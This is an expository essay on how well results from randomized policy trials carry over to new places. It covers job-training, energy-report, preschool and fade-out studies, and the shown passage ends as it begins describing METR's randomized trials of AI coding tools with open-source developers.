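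They conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain why the copies did so much worse. Across all 12 copies, the effect on earnings in years 3 and 4 was a loss of $1,135 (standard error $1,315), well below even the reduced estimates for San Jose. San Jose's success in two separate experiments is further evidence against pure luck. If every site had been equally effective, the same center would have come first among 13 sites and again among four only about one time in 50.

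Researchers can also avoid the winner's curse by using half of the data to choose a site and the other half to measure its effect. But they choose less well with only half the data. In the JOBSTART simulations, the average true effect of the chosen site was more than 25 percent lower with this method.

None of these corrections gives the likely effect in another town, which is what the Labor Department most needed to know. If San Jose's success depended on something particular to San Jose, the best forecast for a copy was close to the JOBSTART average of $776, rather than $6,547 or $3,500. The results from the 12 copies are consistent with that forecast.

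Some large effects do hold up in a second trial. Straight Talk on Evidence gives the example of Per Scholas, a training program for low-income workers. But both of its trials tested the same organization in New York City, so they show that Per Scholas could repeat the effect with new trainees, not that another organization could produce it in another city.

### Job Corps and its nationwide sample

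Job Corps is a federal residential training program for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. The National Job Corps Study avoided hand-picking sites by sampling eligible applicants from across the country in the mid-1990s and randomly assigning about 15,400 of them to the program or a control group. Only about 7 percent of eligible applicants went into the control group, so no center had to turn many people away. The average effect therefore describes the national program of that time, including its weak centers.

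*Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) reports that participants gained in education, committed fewer crimes and earned more for several years. In the fourth year, the program raised their earnings by about 12 percent. The researchers then followed the sample in tax records for nine years. The earnings gains did not last for the sample as a whole, but they did for people who had entered at ages 20 to 24. *Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program* (Schochet, 2021) reports that two decades after entry, this older group was still about 4 percentage points more likely to be working because of Job Corps.

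A four-year study of Job Corps would have missed that gains faded for teenagers but lasted for young adults. The CET copies seemed to show the reverse age pattern. At the faithful sites, people who had entered at 18 or younger gained $4,400 in the fourth year and more in the fifth. But that group had only 115 people, and the result changed when the researchers moved the age cutoff by a year. The Job Corps finding deserves much more weight because it is based on thousands of people.

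### Ranking the Job Corps centers

The Labor Department has long used performance measures to decide which Job Corps contracts to renew. In *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness*, Hong, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) argue that ranking centers by their randomized effects instead can put some of the most effective centers among the worst and some of the least effective among the best, though such a ranking might seem fairer because it shows what each center added.

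Suppose one center is in a city with good community colleges. Its control group earns $12,000 a year and its program group earns $13,000, so its effect is $1,000. A second center is in a town with no other training. Its control group earns $8,000 and its program group earns $10,500, so its effect is $2,500. The second center ranks higher, even though its staff may be no better than average for a town like that and the first center's staff may be excellent.

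Hong, Deutsch and colleagues therefore compare each center with others that face similar local conditions. Nobody can measure all of those conditions, so they use the control group's earnings as a stand-in. Those earnings reflect the local job market, the other programs available and the people who apply. They then check whether a center's program group does better than expected, given its control group's earnings and its clients' initial characteristics. In their simulations, this method misclassified fewer centers than a ranking by raw effects.

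The method depends on control-group earnings capturing the local conditions that matter, but two towns with equal earnings can still differ in ways that make training more useful in one of them. The study also had few people per center, an average of roughly 150 across about 100 centers, which is fewer than San Jose had in JOBSTART.

The adjusted ranking is better for deciding which operators should keep their contracts, since it does not penalize staff for working near a good college. The raw effect matters more for deciding where to add training places, because a mediocre center in a town with no other training may do more good than an excellent one in a city with plenty of it.

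## Which sites agree to take part: JTPA and the Opower energy reports

The Job Corps researchers could describe the national program because they sampled applicants from across the country. Most multi-site experiments need the consent of each site, and the sites that agree may not be typical. The Labor Department ran into this problem in the late 1980s, when it evaluated its main training program.

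The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) paid for training through 649 local agencies. The part for poor adults and young people cost about $1.8 billion a year and served roughly a million people. Each agency chose its own mix of classroom courses, subsidized on-the-job training and job-search help. For the National JTPA Study, researchers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 agencies between 1987 and 1989, and kept the control group out of the program for 18 months.

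### Why most JTPA agencies refused

The researchers planned to draw a random sample of agencies. But no law required an agency to join, and at each one the director, the local business council, the service providers and local officials all had to agree. The researchers instead recruited the most diverse group they could find among agencies willing and able to take part.

*Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* (Heckman 2020) reports that more than 90 percent of the agencies asked to join the JTPA experiment refused. It reproduces a list of concerns from 228 agencies that MDRC contacted while recruiting sites. About 62 percent worried about the ethics or public relations of assigning people by lottery, and 55 percent about denying services to the control group. Another 48 percent were concerned about recruitment, because an agency that must turn some applicants away has to find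 more of them. A quarter feared missing performance targets that affected their funding.

To win agencies over, MDRC let some of them put as few as one in six applicants in the control group, instead of half, and raised compensation sevenfold. The agency in Corpus Christi, Texas, got the state to waive its performance standards during the experiment. The researchers also passed over small agencies and those with administrative problems. The final 16 sites included Oakland, Omaha and Butte, Montana, but not New York, Los Angeles or Chicago.

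The Department of Labor's report on the first 18 months concedes that the sites "may not be representative of the nation." The department's advisers had expected this but recommended volunteer sites anyway, because they saw no point in generalizing from wrong estimates. They had good reason to worry about wrong estimates. When researchers evaluated JTPA's predecessor without random assignment, their estimates for men ranged from a gain of $658 a year to a loss of $690, even though they used the same survey.

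Congress nevertheless treated the results as national. Over 18 months the program raised women's earnings by $539, had little effect on young women, and lowered young men's earnings by $854. In response, Heckman and Jeffrey Smith write, Congress cut funding for the youth program from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995. Heckman and Smith also ran simulations, which showed that the overall estimates would have differed substantially with a different set of sites, according to *External Validity and Partner Selection Bias* (Allcott and Mullainathan, 2012). Nobody measured the program's effects at the agencies that refused, so we can't tell whether the 16 volunteers made JTPA look better or worse than it was.

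Multi-site studies can avoid refusals on this scale. The department's evaluation of JTPA's successor began in 2011 in 28 randomly selected areas, according to the Employment and Training Administration (2015). Participation was voluntary, and roughly nine in ten of the areas the researchers drew agreed to join.

### How volunteering biases an average

Site selection bias arises when treatment effects differ between the sites that join a study and the sites that do not. Random assignment within each site does not prevent it.

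Suppose a program runs in 100 offices. In 40 well-managed offices it raises earnings by $900 a year, and in the other 60 by $100, so the average effect (β) is $420. Twelve of the well-managed offices and three of the others volunteer for a trial. Each of the 15 offices randomizes perfectly and enrolls so many people that sampling error is negligible. The trial finds an average effect of (12 × $900 + 3 × $100) / 15 = $740. This is correct for the 15 offices but $320 too high for all 100.

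The size of the bias depends on three quantities:

bias = r × τ × √[(1 − p) / p]

Here p is the share of sites that take part, τ is the standard deviation of true effects across sites, and r is the correlation between taking part and the size of a site's effect. In the example p is 0.15, τ is about $392 and r is about 0.34, which gives $320. If every site had the same effect, τ would be zero and it would not matter which sites took part.

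When few sites join, even a weak correlation between joining and the size of a site's effect can substantially bias the average. In JTPA, 16 of 649 agencies took part, so a correlation of 0.1 would have moved the average by about 0.6 τ, where τ is the standard deviation of effects across agencies. A random draw of 16 agencies would typically have been off by about 0.25 τ.

The correlation can also be negative. An organization keen to test new ideas may already run several good programs for the same people, so another one would add less.

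### Opower's 111 experiments

Measuring site selection bias requires reliable effect estimates from sites that joined early and from those that did not. Having both is rare because few programs are tested in more than a handful of trials. The best example is the Opower energy reports.

The company Opower mails Home Energy Reports to households on behalf of electric utilities. Each two-page report compares a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbors in homes of similar size and gives tips for using less. Because leaving some households off a mailing list is easy, nearly every utility ran the program as a randomized experiment. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) compiles results from 111 of these experiments, which covered 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

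Allcott and Mullainathan had earlier used a single Opower trial in Minnesota to argue that a nationwide program would save billions of dollars a year. By 2012 they had results from 14 trials, and the effects varied by a factor of two. They acknowledged that their national estimate would have changed by several billion dollars if they had evaluated a different trial first.

In the 2015 study, Allcott asked how well someone with data from the first ten sites could have predicted the average effect at the next 101. Prediction looked promising because the ten sites were spread around the country and had 508,000 households in total, and he had detailed household data, such as income, heating and house size.

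He used two standard methods to adjust for differences between the early and later households. One method estimates how savings vary with household characteristics, then applies that relationship to the average characteristics of the later sites. The other gives more weight to early households that resemble the later ones. The table shows the results for the first year, adjusted for how often each site mailed reports.

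| Sites | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted from household characteristics | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting households | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about half and a third of the true effect, respectively. For a national program, these errors would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

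Adjusting for the household data did not make the prediction more accurate. Reweighting barely changed it, and the other method made it worse. That method predicted larger savings at the later sites because more homes there had electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early trials. Allcott's separate predictions for each later site were not positively correlated with the actual effects.

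The effects at the 111 sites ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 percent. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation of the true site effects, τ, was roughly 0.4 percentage points, so the first ten sites overstated the later average by about one τ. By the formula above, a gap this large requires a correlation of only about 0.3 between being early and having a large effect. The average of ten sites drawn at random would typically have differed from the average of all 111 by about 0.14 points.

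### Why the early utilities had larger effects

Opower's founders started with people they knew, then called other utilities that might be interested. They talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Neither the company nor the utilities knew where the letters would work best. The early sites had larger effects mostly because the things that made a utility willing to join also made its customers more responsive to the letters.

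One factor was the local population. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the Opower program, partly because their states often required them to promote conservation. Customers in these areas also cut their electricity use by more after receiving the letters.

Investor-owned utilities have little reason to help customers buy less electricity, and they were slow to join. More of them signed up once the early trials had gone well and states had tightened their conservation rules. The program reduced electricity use by about half a percentage point less at these utilities than at cooperatives and other nonprofit utilities. Allcott suggests that customers of investor-owned utilities may pay less attention to letters from the company. The success of the early trials therefore helped to bring in sites where the program worked less well.

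Many utilities also deliberately began with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to cut, and added others later. On average, the effect was 0.09 points smaller in each new group of customers than in the previous group at the same utility.

Characteristics of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline in effects from earlier to later sites. They explained more than the household data did, partly because ownership and size vary only between utilities. Income was also clearly linked to savings across utilities. Within the first ten sites, however, households in richer neighborhoods did not save noticeably more than others, so an analyst with only the household data would have had no reason to adjust for income.

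About two-thirds of the decline remains unexplained. Allcott attributes it to unobserved differences between sites. That is plausible, but because the sites started in different years, some of the decline could have come from changes over time that would have reduced the effect even at the original sites.

### Why Opower is the cleanest test

Mailing letters about electricity is very different from running a welfare office or a school, so there is no reason to expect a bias of the same size in a job program. But Opower's simplicity makes it easier to isolate site selection. The letters were nearly identical everywhere, whereas each JTPA agency ran its own version of the program, and Opower had no caseworkers or teachers whose skill could vary. Only about 0.6 percent of households opted out in the first year, and most people did not know they were in a study. The average site had 77,200 households,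 so chance accounts for little of the variation between sites. Most important, researchers later measured the effect at the sites that had not joined at first.

The Opower results are not an argument against random assignment. Allcott also estimated the effect at the first ten sites without the control groups, by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters began. This gave a reduction of 2.92 percent, when the true figure was 1.67 percent. That error is about three times as large as the error from applying the early randomized results directly to the later sites.

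It is less clear how well the 111 sites represent the rest of the country. Multiplying their average effect by the nation's household electricity spending gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion. Allcott lowers this to $1.45 billion after adjusting for differences between Opower's utilities and the other large utilities, which may still be too high if the utilities also differ in ways he could not measure.

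### Hospitals, lenders and school districts

This kind of selection is common in other fields, although researchers can rarely measure the resulting bias. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found that the operation worked fairly well, and its use nearly doubled. Death rates later turned out to be significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better with drugs.

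Of 1,903 organizations that make small loans to poor people, only 35 had worked with the main academic groups that run randomized trials. These 35 were older and much larger than the rest, and had fewer staff per borrower. But such differences do not show how far trial results from the 35 would differ from results at the rest, or in which direction.

The best-known estimate for schools points in the opposite direction from Opower. Bell, Olsen, Orr and Stuart (2016), in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, took the lists of school districts that had joined 11 education studies and looked at how well Reading First, a federal reading program, had worked in those districts. A study of Reading First in the participating districts would have underestimated its effect in the broader population by 0.10 SD. That is a large error for education research,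 where many programs have an average effect no bigger than that. The evidence is weaker than Opower's because the estimates of Reading First's effects did not come from random assignment, but it suggests that sites that volunteer do not always make a program look better than it is.

Belot and James studied a school nutrition experiment that also had a low participation rate among sites, but they found little sign of bias. So low participation is a reason to worry about bias, but doesn't prove it.

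### When sites fear the treatment

Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, uses a mathematical model to argue that the bias can run upward even when a treatment is risky and cautious sites stay out. In the model, each site's manager has a reasonably good idea of whether the treatment will help or harm the people there. If managers would learn little from the experiment, or the burden of taking part is as great as the value of what they would learn, they join only when they expect a benefit. The trial then includes the sites with the best prospects, which biases its results upward.

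Suppose a new type of loan contract would raise repayment by 6 percentage points at 30 percent of lenders and lower it by 4 points at the other 70 percent. On average, repayment would fall by 1 point. If managers can tell which group their lender is in, only the 30 percent that would gain agree to a trial, and the trial finds a gain of 6 points. In this simple version of the model, the bias equals the gap between the two groups' effects (10 points) times the share of sites that refuse (0.7), so it grows as more sites refuse. Repeating the trial at other willing lenders would produce the same bias.

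Ahlin also argues that when fewer than half of sites are willing to take part, simply comparing places that adopted a treatment with places that did not can be less biased than an experiment. This depends on special assumptions about how sites differ, and he has no data to test it. The model is more useful for explaining why sites refuse. If managers value what they would learn, taking part is a small burden, and only a small share of their clients has to receive the treatment, the model predicts that every site will join and there will be no bias.

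The model fits JTPA less well. The JTPA agencies already ran the program, and they worried most about the lottery and the control group. The program's effect at an agency that refused for such reasons could be large or small. The bias can even be downward if the people who benefit most are the least willing to risk being in the control group. This may be true of programmers who decline a trial of AI tools because they don't want to work without them.

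## Head Start and the fade-out of education effects

Head Start, which began in 1965, is the U.S. government's preschool program for children from low-income families. It also provides medical and dental care, meals and help for parents. When Congress renewed the program in 1998, it ordered a study of Head Start's effect on children nationwide. The Head Start Impact Study avoided most of the site selection bias that affected the JTPA study, because the researchers sampled centers from a national list instead of looking for volunteers. But the average effect they found still depended heavily on when they measured it.

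### A national sample of Head Start centers

*Head Start Impact Study* (Puma, Bell and colleagues, 2010) randomly sampled 84 local agencies and 383 centers in 23 states. In the fall of 2002, it randomly assigned 4,667 newly entering three- and four-year-olds to an offer of a Head Start place or to a control group.

A lottery needs more applicants than places, so the researchers left out the 15 percent of programs with too few extra applicants to form a control group, as well as programs for tribes and migrant farm workers. The results therefore describe communities where Head Start had too few places, which is still most of the country.

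Families in the control group could use any other child care or preschool, and about 60 percent of them did. Control children who had applied at age three could enter Head Start a year later, and half of them did. For the three-year-olds, the study therefore measures the benefit of starting a year earlier. Only the results for the four-year-olds compare a year of Head Start with the care they would otherwise have had before kindergarten.

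### Effects from preschool to third grade

At the end of the program year, four-year-olds offered a place in Head Start scored higher than the control group by 0.25 SD in naming letters, 0.22 SD in identifying letters and words, and 0.09 SD in vocabulary. They were not measurably ahead in math. In vocabulary, the average Head Start child was at the 31st percentile of American children of that age and the average control group child was at the 27th, so the program closed only a small part of the gap with better-off children.

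A year later, when the children finished kindergarten, the researchers could not detect any cognitive effect in this group. In first grade they found one effect, of 0.09 SD on the vocabulary test. The three-year-olds had slightly broader gains at the end of their first year, including 0.18 SD in vocabulary and 0.15 SD in math. By first grade, the researchers found only one cognitive effect in this younger group too, of 0.08 SD in oral comprehension.

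Even these two effects may be due to chance. The researchers examined about 20 cognitive outcomes for each age group in first grade, and they reported any effect that chance would produce less than 10 percent of the time. If Head Start had no lasting effect, about two outcomes in each group would still pass that test. But the study could detect effects of 0.08 or 0.09 SD, so it would probably have detected the early literacy gains of more than 0.20 SD if they had lasted.

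The researchers tested the children again at the end of third grade. The Administration for Children and Families' *Third Grade Follow-up to the Head Start Impact Study* (2012) again reported one remaining cognitive effect for each age group. For the children who had entered at age four, the effect was on a reading test (Education Week, 2012). The Hechinger Report also noted some negative results, including a greater likelihood of repeating a grade. Parents of the older group described their children's behavior more favorably than parents in the control group did, while teachers described it less favorably.

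Some subgroups seemed to keep their gains, but the pattern is not convincing. Lasting cognitive benefits appeared among children who had entered at age three and whose parents reported no symptoms of depression, and among children who had entered at age four and whose parents reported mild or severe symptoms. There is no obvious reason why depression would matter in opposite ways for the two ages, and a search through many subgroups could produce both results by chance.

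### What the control children did instead

The table shows where the four-year-olds were in the spring of the program year.

| Main care setting | Offered Head Start | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 76.7% | 13.8% | +62.9 points |
| Another preschool or child care center | 11.1% | 35.3% | −24.2 points |
| At home with parents | 9.1% | 39.7% | −30.6 points |
| Other care, such as a family day care home | 3.1% | 11.2% | −8.1 points |

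The offer raised Head Start attendance by 62.9 percentage points. More than a third of that increase (24.2 points) came from children who would otherwise have gone to other preschools. For these children, the study compares Head Start with those preschools.

The effect of the offer is a weighted average of two different effects:

effect of the offer = 0.387 × (effect compared with home or other care) + 0.242 × (effect compared with another center)

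This assumes that the offer made no difference to children whose type of care it did not change. The offer raised scores for identifying letters and words by 0.22 SD. If Head Start had the same effect compared with either alternative, that effect was 0.22 / 0.629 = 0.35 SD. If other centers taught these skills just as well as Head Start did, the effect compared with another center was zero, and the effect compared with home or other care was 0.22 / 0.387 = 0.57 SD. The average effect of the offer is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is true.

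Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters (2016) tried to separate the two effects. Nobody can observe where a particular Head Start child would have gone without the offer, so researchers have to infer it from the choices of similar families in the control group. According to Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs of an Early Childhood Mathematics*, Kline and Walters found larger effects at the end of the program year for children who would probably have stayed at home. In another analysis, Zhai and others found that effects also lasted better when Head Start children were compared with control children who had stayed at home. This evidence is weaker than the main results because parents who keep a child at home differ from parents who find another preschool, and random assignment does not remove that difference.

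Head Start could therefore have a modest average effect and still greatly benefit children who would otherwise not attend preschool. Its net cost may also be lower than it seems, because a child who leaves another publicly funded center for Head Start frees a place there.

The alternatives to Head Start also differed from place to place, and Bloom and Weiland (2015) found that the treatment contrast varied substantially across centers. Ranking the centers by their effects would therefore raise the same problem as in Job Corps. The estimates would also be very noisy, because the study averaged only 12 children per center.

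A weak treatment contrast can explain why Head Start's initial effects were modest. It explains less fully why they shrank, because a child who gained 0.57 SD compared with staying at home must still have lost most of that lead by first grade.

### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program

Durkin, Lipsey, Farran and Wiesen (2022) studied Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program for children from low-income families. At sites with more applicants than places, researchers randomly assigned applicants to an offer of a place or a waiting list. The children offered a place were ahead at the end of the program year, but the advantage faded, and from third through sixth grade they scored lower on state tests than the control group. The gap was widest in sixth grade.

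Ordinary fade-out would bring the difference to zero but would not make it negative. Something about the program, or about how schools treated the children afterward, must have left them worse off, and the experiment does not show what. Better preschools in the control group could explain the result if they built skills that early tests miss and later tests require, but they are not an obvious explanation, because the program children scored higher at first.

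Given the Tennessee result, a forecaster who sees an early gain cannot assume that the worst later outcome is no effect. But one state's program is not enough to conclude that public preschool usually does harm, and the few third-grade effects of Head Start had no clear direction.

### How much effects fade in 87 comparisons

Fade-out also occurs outside preschool and in outcomes other than test scores. For example, Riverside's early earnings advantage over other GAIN counties disappeared. To measure how common fade-out is in education, Watts and colleagues collected 87 comparisons of a program with a control group from 69 randomized studies. The programs included phonics lessons, preschool curricula, drug prevention and social skills training, and lasted a little over seven months on average. The researchers used only outcomes that the original studies measured the same way at the end of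 the program and at least six months later. Using the same measure matters because a change of test can look like a change in effect.

The average effect was 0.30 SD when the program ended, 0.21 SD after 6 to 12 months, and 0.07 SD after one to two years. Beyond two years it was around 0.10 SD, but few studies lasted that long. The studies with longer follow-ups had started with larger effects, so the averages probably understate how far a typical program's effect falls.

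Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the same collection of trials, remeasured outcomes had an average initial effect of 0.29 SD, compared with 0.20 SD for all outcomes. Researchers apparently preferred to follow up their most promising results. Some of those results would have been partly due to luck, like the estimate for the San Jose training center, and would have shrunk at the next measurement even if the children had kept all their gains.

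From these data, Watts and colleagues derived a rule for forecasting an effect 6 to 12 months after a program ends:

later effect = 0.46 × initial effect + 0.06

For a program with an initial effect of 0.30 SD, the forecast is 0.46 × 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.198, or about 0.20 SD, which is two-thirds of the initial effect. For a program that starts at 0.50 SD, the forecast is 0.29 SD, or 58 percent. The rule predicts that smaller effects fade proportionally less, and that effects below about 0.11 SD do not fade at all.

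The researchers also suggest a simpler rule: cut the initial effect in half. By their own formula, this is too pessimistic for most effects of ordinary size, because the formula adds a constant of 0.06 SD, the average later effect of a program with no measured initial effect. The constant may represent benefits that the first test missed. But it may also contain error and peculiarities of individual studies, in which case it would be less likely to appear elsewhere. A cautious forecaster could leave it out, which would lower the forecast for a program with an initial effect of 0.30 SD from 0.20 to 0.14 SD.

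The formula describes the average program, and individual programs vary a great deal around it. The share of the initial effect that persists has a standard deviation across studies of 0.24, and the constant has a standard deviation of 0.11 SD. If these vary independently, the forecast for a single program that starts at 0.30 SD has a standard deviation of

√[(0.30 × 0.24)² + 0.11²] ≈ 0.13 SD

If the later effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of such programs would have a later effect between 0.07 and 0.33 SD, and roughly one in five would not fade. The observed share was close to one in five, with 37 of 199 initial effects above 0.20 SD not having shrunk a year later.

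It would be useful to know in advance which programs will be in that fifth, but none of the 12 features that Watts and colleagues tested identified a group of programs whose effects lasted in full. Other researchers had proposed these features, which included the children's age, the program's length and whether it involved parents. Programs for children over seven kept more of their initial effect than programs for younger children (56 percent against 33 percent), and programs with a narrow focus kept more than broad ones. But with 12 tests, differences of this size could easily be chance, and the age difference was reversed after one to two years. A model that included all the features left most of the variation between studies in the persistence rate unexplained. The researchers also read through the 37 effects that had not faded and found no obvious pattern.

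The type of skill does not do much to predict which effects last either. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, by Hart, Bailey and colleagues, used 86 trials with 56,662 participants to test the popular theory that social and emotional skills last longer than academic ones and explain the long-term success of some early programs. Effects on both kinds of skill faded at similar rates over 6 to 12 months. After one to two years, cognitive effects had lasted slightly better, if anything.

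The evidence for one- to two-year forecasts is much thinner. It comes from only 90 outcomes, and the estimated persistence rate changes with the statistical method. A school district that has only an end-of-program result can make a reasonable guess about the following spring, but not about the years after that.

### Why effects fade

The Head Start results include a clear example of control-group catch-up. At the end of the program year, four-year-olds who had been offered a place in Head Start were well ahead of the control group in naming letters. By the end of kindergarten, 55 percent of them could recognize all their letters, compared with 58 percent of the control group. Kindergarten teachers teach the alphabet to everyone, and children who already know it have less left to learn.

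Catch-up should be fastest for skills that schools will soon teach anyway. Some researchers therefore recommend that programs concentrate on important skills that they can improve and that children would not otherwise learn. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because few skills clearly meet all three conditions.

Program children may also forget. Learning often slows after a period of rapid progress, and people can forget a lot of what they learned quickly. An earlier analysis of some of the preschool mathematics sites that Watts, Botvin and colleagues later studied found that program children forgot more in the following year than control children did. (Skill loss after AI use raises a related question, but there the person may have stopped practicing a skill that she already had.)

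Some initial effects may be large partly because the test is too close to the lessons. Suppose a program spends ten weeks teaching children 40 words and then tests them on those words. The effect will be large, but it will be a poor measure of the children's general vocabulary. A year later, the control children will have come across many of the same words, and the program children will have no broader advantage. This is a plausible reason why some of the largest initial effects fade, but Watts and colleagues did not test it directly.

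Another explanation is that fade-out results from poor schooling after preschool. If kindergarten teachers spend the year on counting and letters, a child who arrives with those skills has no chance to build on them. In this view, good preschool followed by good schooling produces lasting gains. *Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last* makes this argument for language programs, citing a 20-week literacy and language program that still had an effect of 0.22 SD on early reading three to five years later among children whose parents had little education.

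The explanation appeals to supporters of preschool because it suggests a remedy, which is better teaching in later schooling. Control children attend the same schools, so better teaching would help them learn what they missed while it helped program children build on what they know. Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on which group gains more.

### Preschool mathematics in five cities

Watts, Botvin and colleagues tested this with four randomized trials of a preschool mathematics curriculum called Building Blocks in five U.S. cities, including Boston, Buffalo, San Diego and New York. Teachers learned to bring mathematics into everyday play and to teach small groups of children in steps, from reciting numbers to solving simple problems. The control children attended preschool without the curriculum.

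The analysis covered 3,381 children in 166 schools. The original researchers had grouped similar schools before randomizing them, and Watts, Botvin and colleagues treated each of 41 such groups as a small experiment. The average effect on mathematics scores was 0.26 SD at the end of preschool and 0.10 SD a year later. At the end of preschool, effects ranged across cities from zero in New York to 0.67 SD in Buffalo.

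Groups of schools with larger initial effects also had larger effects a year later, and about 40 percent of the initial difference remained. This is close to the 46 percent in the broader collection of trials. In the few groups of schools where the program children had done worse than the control children at the end of preschool, much of that gap had also closed by the end of kindergarten.

Watts, Botvin and colleagues found that, among groups of schools with the same initial effect, each additional SD of learning by the control children in kindergarten was associated with a later effect that was 0.53 SD smaller. The opposite would be expected if poor later schooling caused fade-out, because effects should then have lasted best where children learned the most in kindergarten.

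That number needs careful interpretation, because some of it is arithmetic:

later gap = initial gap + what program children learn − what control children learn

The gap has to shrink if control children learn more and program children do not, so the fairer test uses the average learning of both groups together, which is not biased in either direction by construction. Each additional SD of average learning was associated with a later effect 0.45 SD smaller (95 percent confidence interval about −0.92 to +0.02). This result narrowly misses statistical significance, so it is not firm evidence that good kindergartens speed up fade-out, but it is fairly good evidence that they do not prevent it, at least for this curriculum.

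Caution is also warranted because most of the 41 groups contained too few schools for random assignment to make the program and control children alike, so the researchers used earlier test scores to adjust for differences. Some schools in Boston and Buffalo also switched between the program and control groups after randomization. The researchers call their analysis exploratory. However, leaving out any one city did not change the main pattern much, and a separate review of earlier studies also found no consistent evidence that good later schooling preserves preschool effects.

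Program quality also explained little. After controlling for the initial effect, the researchers found that better mathematics teaching in preschool did not predict a larger effect a year later. Good teaching presumably raised the initial effect, which then faded like any other. The effect even faded slightly faster where the curriculum had added the most mathematics time. The researchers suggest that control children in those places had received little mathematics in preschool and responded strongly when they were taught it in kindergarten.

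A better kindergarten can shrink the measured effect of preschool while raising the scores of both program and control children. Suppose that program children finish preschool with 60 points on a test and control children with 50. In one district, an ordinary kindergarten raises the scores to 80 and 76, respectively. In another, an excellent kindergarten raises them to 90 and 89. The preschool effect has faded from 10 points to 4 in the first district and to 1 in the second, but both groups score higher in the second. The remaining effect measures how much the earlier program still matters, not how well the pupils are doing.

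### Adult outcomes after test-score effects have faded

Some programs seem to have helped people as adults even though their effects on test scores had disappeared. Boston used a lottery to assign places in its public preschools. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023) found no difference in elementary school test scores between lottery winners and losers, but the winners went further in their education. The Perry Preschool Program, a small experiment from the 1960s, raised children's IQ scores at first, but the effect had fallen to about zero by third grade. Researchers later reported benefits in adulthood, including less crime among the men.

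Well-known examples are a poor guide to how common this pattern is. Perry had only about 120 participants and many outcomes, and researchers have analyzed the data in many ways. A reanalysis by Michael Anderson found only weak support for the effect on men's crime.

Hart and colleagues therefore looked for every randomized U.S. education program that ended before high school and whose effects were measured both when it ended and in adulthood. They found 29, including Tennessee's STAR experiment with small classes, Perry and several drug-prevention programs. They included outcomes that the original researchers had not emphasized, sometimes calculating the effects themselves from tables of averages.

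When the researchers averaged the outcomes within each program first, the typical effect fell from 0.14 SD at the end of the program to 0.07 SD after 6 to 12 months, 0.06 SD after one to two years, and 0.04 SD in adulthood. When they counted every outcome separately, the adult effect was 0.11 SD. On either measure, the adult effects were about as large as those one to two years after the program, so the effects did not disappear for years and then return strongly. Most programs probably had a small benefit throughout, too small for a single study to detect.

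This would explain why individual studies so often seem to show effects disappearing and returning. The programs had an average of 916 participants at the start. A study of that size that loses a fifth of its participants can reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or more, several times the typical adult effect. A real effect of 0.05 SD will therefore go undetected in most years, but in some years chance will make it look like a surprising success.

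An effect of 0.05 SD could still justify a cheap program that reaches many children, since in these data it corresponds to about 3 percentage points in college enrollment. The set of 29 had slightly smaller initial effects than the broader collection of trials, so it does not seem to consist only of unusual successes.

How the benefits reach adulthood is mostly unexplained. If early skills lead to later success, programs with larger initial effects should also have larger adult effects. The relationship was weak:

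adult effect = 0.13 × initial effect + 0.03

Most of the average adult effect of 0.04 SD therefore comes from the constant, which is unrelated to the measured initial effect. Hart and colleagues put the unexplained share at 75 percent, although neither number in the formula is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 0.13 also depends on a few programs, falling to 0.04 without Perry and rising to 0.21 without Higher Achievement, an after-school program for middle school students.

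One possible explanation is that a temporary gain can help a child get into a better school or a more demanding class, which keeps benefiting the child after the original gain has gone. Hart and colleagues prefer a broader version of this idea, in which a program has small effects on many skills, relationships and opportunities, and these effects keep reinforcing each other while the effect on any one skill fades. Their simulations of this process resemble the observed pattern, but the researchers did not set out to test the theory, and an explanation with so many small causes is hard to disprove.

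Effects measured one to two years after a program predicted adult outcomes better than those measured on its last day. Among the 13 programs with such data, an effect 0.10 SD larger at that point predicted an adult effect about 0.09 SD larger. Thirteen programs are too few to make that figure reliable, but an evaluator who can run only one follow-up would probably learn more by waiting a year or two than by testing children again within a few months.

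## Two trials of AI tools with open-source programmers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, ran two trials with programmers who contribute to open-source projects. It randomly assigned tasks, whereas the job-training and preschool experiments randomly assigned people. The programmers could use AI for some of their own tasks but not the others. AI slowed them down in the first trial. In the second it seemed to speed them up a little, but METR considers those figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

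### The first trial, February to June 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks. The tasks were real bug fixes and improvements in projects they regularly contributed to, and took two hours on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

The developers described each task in advance and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. They could use AI on 136 tasks and not on the other 110. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

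Developers did not have to use AI when it was allowed, so the trial estimates an intention-to-treat effect. Compliance was good in a sample of screen recordings, where developers used AI on about 84 percent of the tasks where it was allowed and on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was banned.

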